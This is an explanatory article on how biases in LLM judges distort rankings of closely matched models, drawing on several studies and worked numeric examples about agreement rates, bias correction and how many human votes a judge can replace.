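A ranking of leading models may have hardly any of the clear pairs that keep a ranking of 200 varied texts roughly right. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared rankings of 18 models by 12 AI judges with the models' Arena ratings. The best judges' rankings correlated above 0.9 with Arena's, but almost every judge did much worse on pairs of models with similar ratings.

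With GPT-4o as the judge and prompts from AlpacaEval, a widely used test set, Kendall's tau fell by 25 points for models within about 40 Arena points of each other, which means the share of model pairs in the right order fell by 12.5 percentage points. A model with a 40-point lead wins about 56% of votes. Gao and colleagues excluded pairs whose Arena ratings had overlapping margins of error, so human voters had clearly favored one model in each pair that the judge misordered. Part of the fall may still come from the prompts, because Arena users had voted on different ones.

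More verdicts would fix such mistakes if the mistakes were random, but not if the judge consistently preferred one model. Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024) measured this kind of preference in *JuStRank*. They had 48 judges score 63 models' answers to 500 prompts, then compared the resulting rankings with Arena's. Eight of the judges were reward models, and the other 40 were ten language models that each scored responses in four ways. The best judge reached a tau of 0.83, which puts about one pair of models in twelve in the wrong order.

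For each judge, the researchers calculated how far the win rates it gave each model differed from those in the human votes. Most judges shared some of these differences. Many ranked the model Athene-70B first, and the judges' median rank for GPT-4-0613 was 38th, although voters had put it 27th. Combining judges that share a preference will not remove it. As in Gao and colleagues' study, people had voted on different prompts from those the judges saw, so some of the apparent bias may come from the prompts.

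Judges whose bias varied more from model to model tended to produce worse rankings (correlation −0.56). Gera and colleagues also found that some judges exaggerate real differences. When people preferred the stronger model about 80% of the time, one Llama judge tended to prefer it more than 90% of the time. Judges that exaggerated more tended to produce better rankings (correlation 0.55). Exaggeration makes a judge's win rates inaccurate, but it mostly doesn't change which model comes out ahead.

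### Three models and a slight bias

Suppose people prefer model A to model B in 52% of comparisons, B to C in 52%, and A to C in 54%. An AI judge matches these rates, except that a bias toward C's style adds 6 percentage points to C's win rate against each of the other models. The judge then prefers C to A in 52% of comparisons, C to B in 54%, and A to B in 52%, so it ranks the models C, A, B instead of A, B, C.

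| Comparisons per pair of models | Human votes put A above C | Judge puts A above C | Judge puts B above C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 79% | 34% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 10% | under 1% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | under 0.01% | nearly 0% |

With 100 comparisons, the judge still has a one-in-three chance of putting A above C because of random error. With 10,000, it almost always puts C first, and a significance test would confirm only that the judge prefers C.

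The bias would be hard to detect from the judge's agreement with individual voters. If voters split 54 to 46 on the comparisons whose verdicts the bias changes, switching 6% of the verdicts lowers agreement by only half a percentage point. The same bias would not reverse the ranking of models further apart. If A won 70% of votes against C, the judge would still prefer A 64% of the time.

A bias of 6 points is small compared with the biases that have been measured. Han and Kim, whose judges produced very different rankings of nine strong models, compared each judge's average scores for five companies' models with the voters' averages. Of the 25 differences, 22 were larger than 6 points. Even Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the judge that agreed with voters most often, favoured Google's models by 15.5 points.

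### How many human votes a judge can replace

Human votes can reveal a judge's bias, which can then be subtracted from its scores. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) worked out how much human labelling this can save. They define a judge's bias towards a model as the difference between the average score the judge gives it and its true average score. A bias that is the same for every model doesn't affect the ranking, but one that varies between models can make the ranking wrong even when the judge is accurate.

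In an extreme case, a judge reverses the ranking of two models. Suppose it answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly and marks the models against its own answers. The weaker model gets the same 80% right and 5% more, for a true score of 85%. The better model gets the same 80% right and 15% more, for a true score of 95%. The judge marks the extra correct answers wrong and the models' wrong answers right, so it gives the weaker model 95% and the better one 85%.

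High agreement does not rule out such errors. A judge that agrees with the true scores 85% of the time could overrate one model by 15 points and underrate another by 15, so 85% agreement alone guarantees the right order only for models more than 30 points apart. For models 2 points apart, the guarantee requires agreement above 99%. These figures assume the worst case, in which all of the judge's errors favour one model and count against the other.

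Dorner and colleagues then considered methods that average a large number of judge verdicts and use a small number of true labels to estimate and remove the judge's bias. Their main theorem covers a judge that agrees with the true scores at least half of the time, but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds at its own task. With such a judge, no unbiased method can be more precise than doubling the number of true labels, however many verdicts the judge gives, so human labelling costs can fall by at most half.

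The condition suits a new model that is better at answering questions than its judge. It does not suit a comparison between two evenly matched models, since each wins about half the votes and most judges agree with voters more often than that. Dorner and colleagues also give a more general limit that still applies:

greatest effective increase in human labels = 1 / (1 − ρ²)

Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human votes. If two models win equally often according to both, ρ is twice the agreement rate minus one, which gives these limits:

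| Judge's agreement with voters | ρ | 1,000 human votes plus unlimited judge verdicts are worth at most |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.2 | 1,042 human votes |
| 70% | 0.4 | 1,190 human votes |
| 85% | 0.7 | 1,961 human votes |

The last row fits what Dorner and colleagues found on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 nearly doubled the value of the human labels for some models but never fully did. On close pairs, the agreement ceiling alone keeps the saving in human labels small. If people split 70 to 30 on every pair, no judge can do better than the second row.

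The saving is small because measuring the judge's bias takes many votes. With 1,000 votes between two evenly matched models, the win rate has a margin of error of 3.1 points. If the judge agrees with 65% of those votes, the estimate of its bias has a margin of error of 3.7 points. Anyone with enough votes to correct the judge could estimate the win rate more precisely from the votes alone.

Han and Kim's two best judges were often more reliable than an equal number of human votes, but identifying those judges required human votes.

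Dorner and colleagues accept that savings could be larger when judging is much easier than the task, or when there is plenty of data to train a specialised judge. Arena's AutoEval system, trained on its users' votes, may be an example of the second case. It replaces human votes only for the model under test and combines the results with live human votes on other models.

### Choosing one response

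In selection, errors on different prompts cannot cancel. If a judge picks the worse response to one question, a lucky pick on another does not restore what the first user lost. However, the loss is only the difference in quality between the two responses, so an error on a close pair costs little here as well. For a judge that picks the better of two responses with the Bradley-Terry probability, the average loss is the margin times the chance of an error:

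| Margin (d) | Chance of picking the worse response | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 45% | 0.09 |
| 1.3 | 21% | 0.28 |
| 3 | 5% | 0.14 |

This judge's errors reduce quality most at intermediate margins, where they are still fairly common and each one has a noticeable effect. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* gives an example with four responses of quality 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. Confusing the last three lowers the quality of the selected response by at most 0.02, but missing the best one lowers it by at least 0.20.

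When all the responses come from one model and are nearly equal, the judge's choice makes little difference, and the computation used to generate several responses may be wasted. In the best-of-four test described earlier, the judge captured only 21% of the possible gain. The measured margin can also be misleading. Two solutions to a math problem may look almost identical and receive similar scores although only one is correct, and choosing the wrong one is a serious error.

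### Which figure to check

A single overall agreement rate is a poor guide for all of these uses, because it mixes pairs that matter with pairs that don't. More useful figures are:

| Use | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Ranking texts or models of widely varying quality | Correlation with a human ranking, and accuracy on clear pairs |
| Ordering a few models of similar strength | The judge's bias towards each model, compared with the gaps between the models |
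| Choosing among responses to one prompt | Share of the possible gain captured, on responses from the model that developers will use |
| Estimating how often people prefer one model | Correlation between verdicts and votes, which limits how many human votes the judge can replace |

Accuracy on close pairs matters most in the second case, but even there the ranking also depends on whether the errors favour one model. A judge that is right on 55% of close pairs can order the models correctly if its errors fall evenly on all of them, while one that is right on 65% can get the order wrong if most of its errors favour the same model.
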